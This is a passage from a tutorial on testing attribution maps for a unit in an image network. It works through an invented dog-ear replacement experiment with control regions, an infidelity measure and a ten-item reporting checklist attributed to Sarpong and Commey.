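5. Replace the ear. Then, in a fresh copy, replace a control region of the same size and shape, with edges about as strong and at a similar distance from the centre of the receptive field. Both edits create a seam, so the control shows how much the seam itself matters.
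6. Keep the ear and replace everything around it, then replace the whole picture.
7. If the model has feedback, or a prompt that enters the image encoder, repeat the edits with that input switched off.
8. Compare the predicted changes with the measured ones. Repeat the test on new photographs and with a different replacement picture.

The numbers in this example are invented. A unit in a feedforward network has an activation of 3.0 on the dog photograph and 0.3 on the rug. The map attributes 2.0 of the 2.7 difference to the ear, 0.2 to the control region and 0.5 to the rest of the picture. The last three columns show how far the activation might actually fall.

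| Part replaced | Fall predicted by the map | If the ear drives the unit | If the surroundings drive it | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Control region | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everything except the ear | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole picture | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the ear drives the unit, the measurements are close to the map's predictions, and replacing the ear affects the unit six times as much as replacing the control region.

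If the surroundings drive the unit, replacing the ear has no more effect than replacing the control region, and the ear alone barely activates the unit. These results refute the map. Its scores still add up to 2.7, so checking completeness wouldn't have revealed the error.

If either is enough, replacing the ear also does very little, but the ear alone keeps the activation at 2.6. The ear can activate this unit but wasn't necessary in this photograph. Someone who only replaced the ear couldn't have distinguished this case from the previous one.

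Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity that summarises such comparisons:

average over edits of (predicted change − measured change)²

For the first three edits, infidelity is 0.03 if the ear drives the unit, 1.93 if the surroundings do, and 1.00 if either is enough. Infidelity depends on which edits the researcher includes and doesn't show why a prediction failed, so the researcher should report the individual results with it.

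Even when the map passes, the claim can be wrong about what the pixels represent. Suppose the researcher draws a plain dark arc on the rug, in the shape of the ear's outline, and the activation is 2.8. The map was right about which pixels mattered, but the unit responds to arcs, and the ear happened to contain one. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 suggest that this is likely for an early feature. Trying a cat's ear, a folded leaf and other similar shapes would help the researcher describe the unit more accurately.

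If the image encoder receives text, the effect of replacing the ear may also depend on the prompt, as the effect of removing the fruit bowl did. In that case, the claim should include the prompt.

A test on one photograph can refute the attribution map for that photograph, but testing a general claim about a unit, such as that it detects dog ears, requires many photographs. The researcher should choose them without looking at the maps and include pictures without dogs that strongly activate the unit. If most of the pictures without dogs contain wheels or cups, "ear detector" is a bad name for the unit.

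### Reporting the test

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. The table applies it to the invented ear test.

| What to report | Entry for the ear test |
|---|---|
| Model and the number to explain | Network, layer, unit and position, before the ReLU |
| What counts as a feature, and how the map displays it | Pixels, added up by region, with signs kept |
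| Baseline | The rug photograph |
| What "missing" means | Pixels from the same position in the rug photograph |
| Path or sampling method | Straight blend from rug to dog in 200 steps |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to 2.7, with no guarantee for a single region |
| Approximation error and randomness | Sum within 1% of 2.7, no random sampling |
| Randomisation check | Map changes with random weights in this unit and earlier layers |
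| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.03, and the map's largest change under slight noise |
| Known weaknesses | Seams around the edits, strongly correlated pixels |

The checklist also helps when two methods produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same number, group the pixels in the same way, use the same baseline and have small approximation errors. The difference counts as a real disagreement between the methods only if all four conditions hold.

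The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and a researcher could complete every item for a misleading map. It also wasn't designed for features inside a network. For a claim like the one about the ear, a report should also state the control region, the results of swapping the surroundings, whether any feedback or prompt was active, and the threshold the researcher set in advance.
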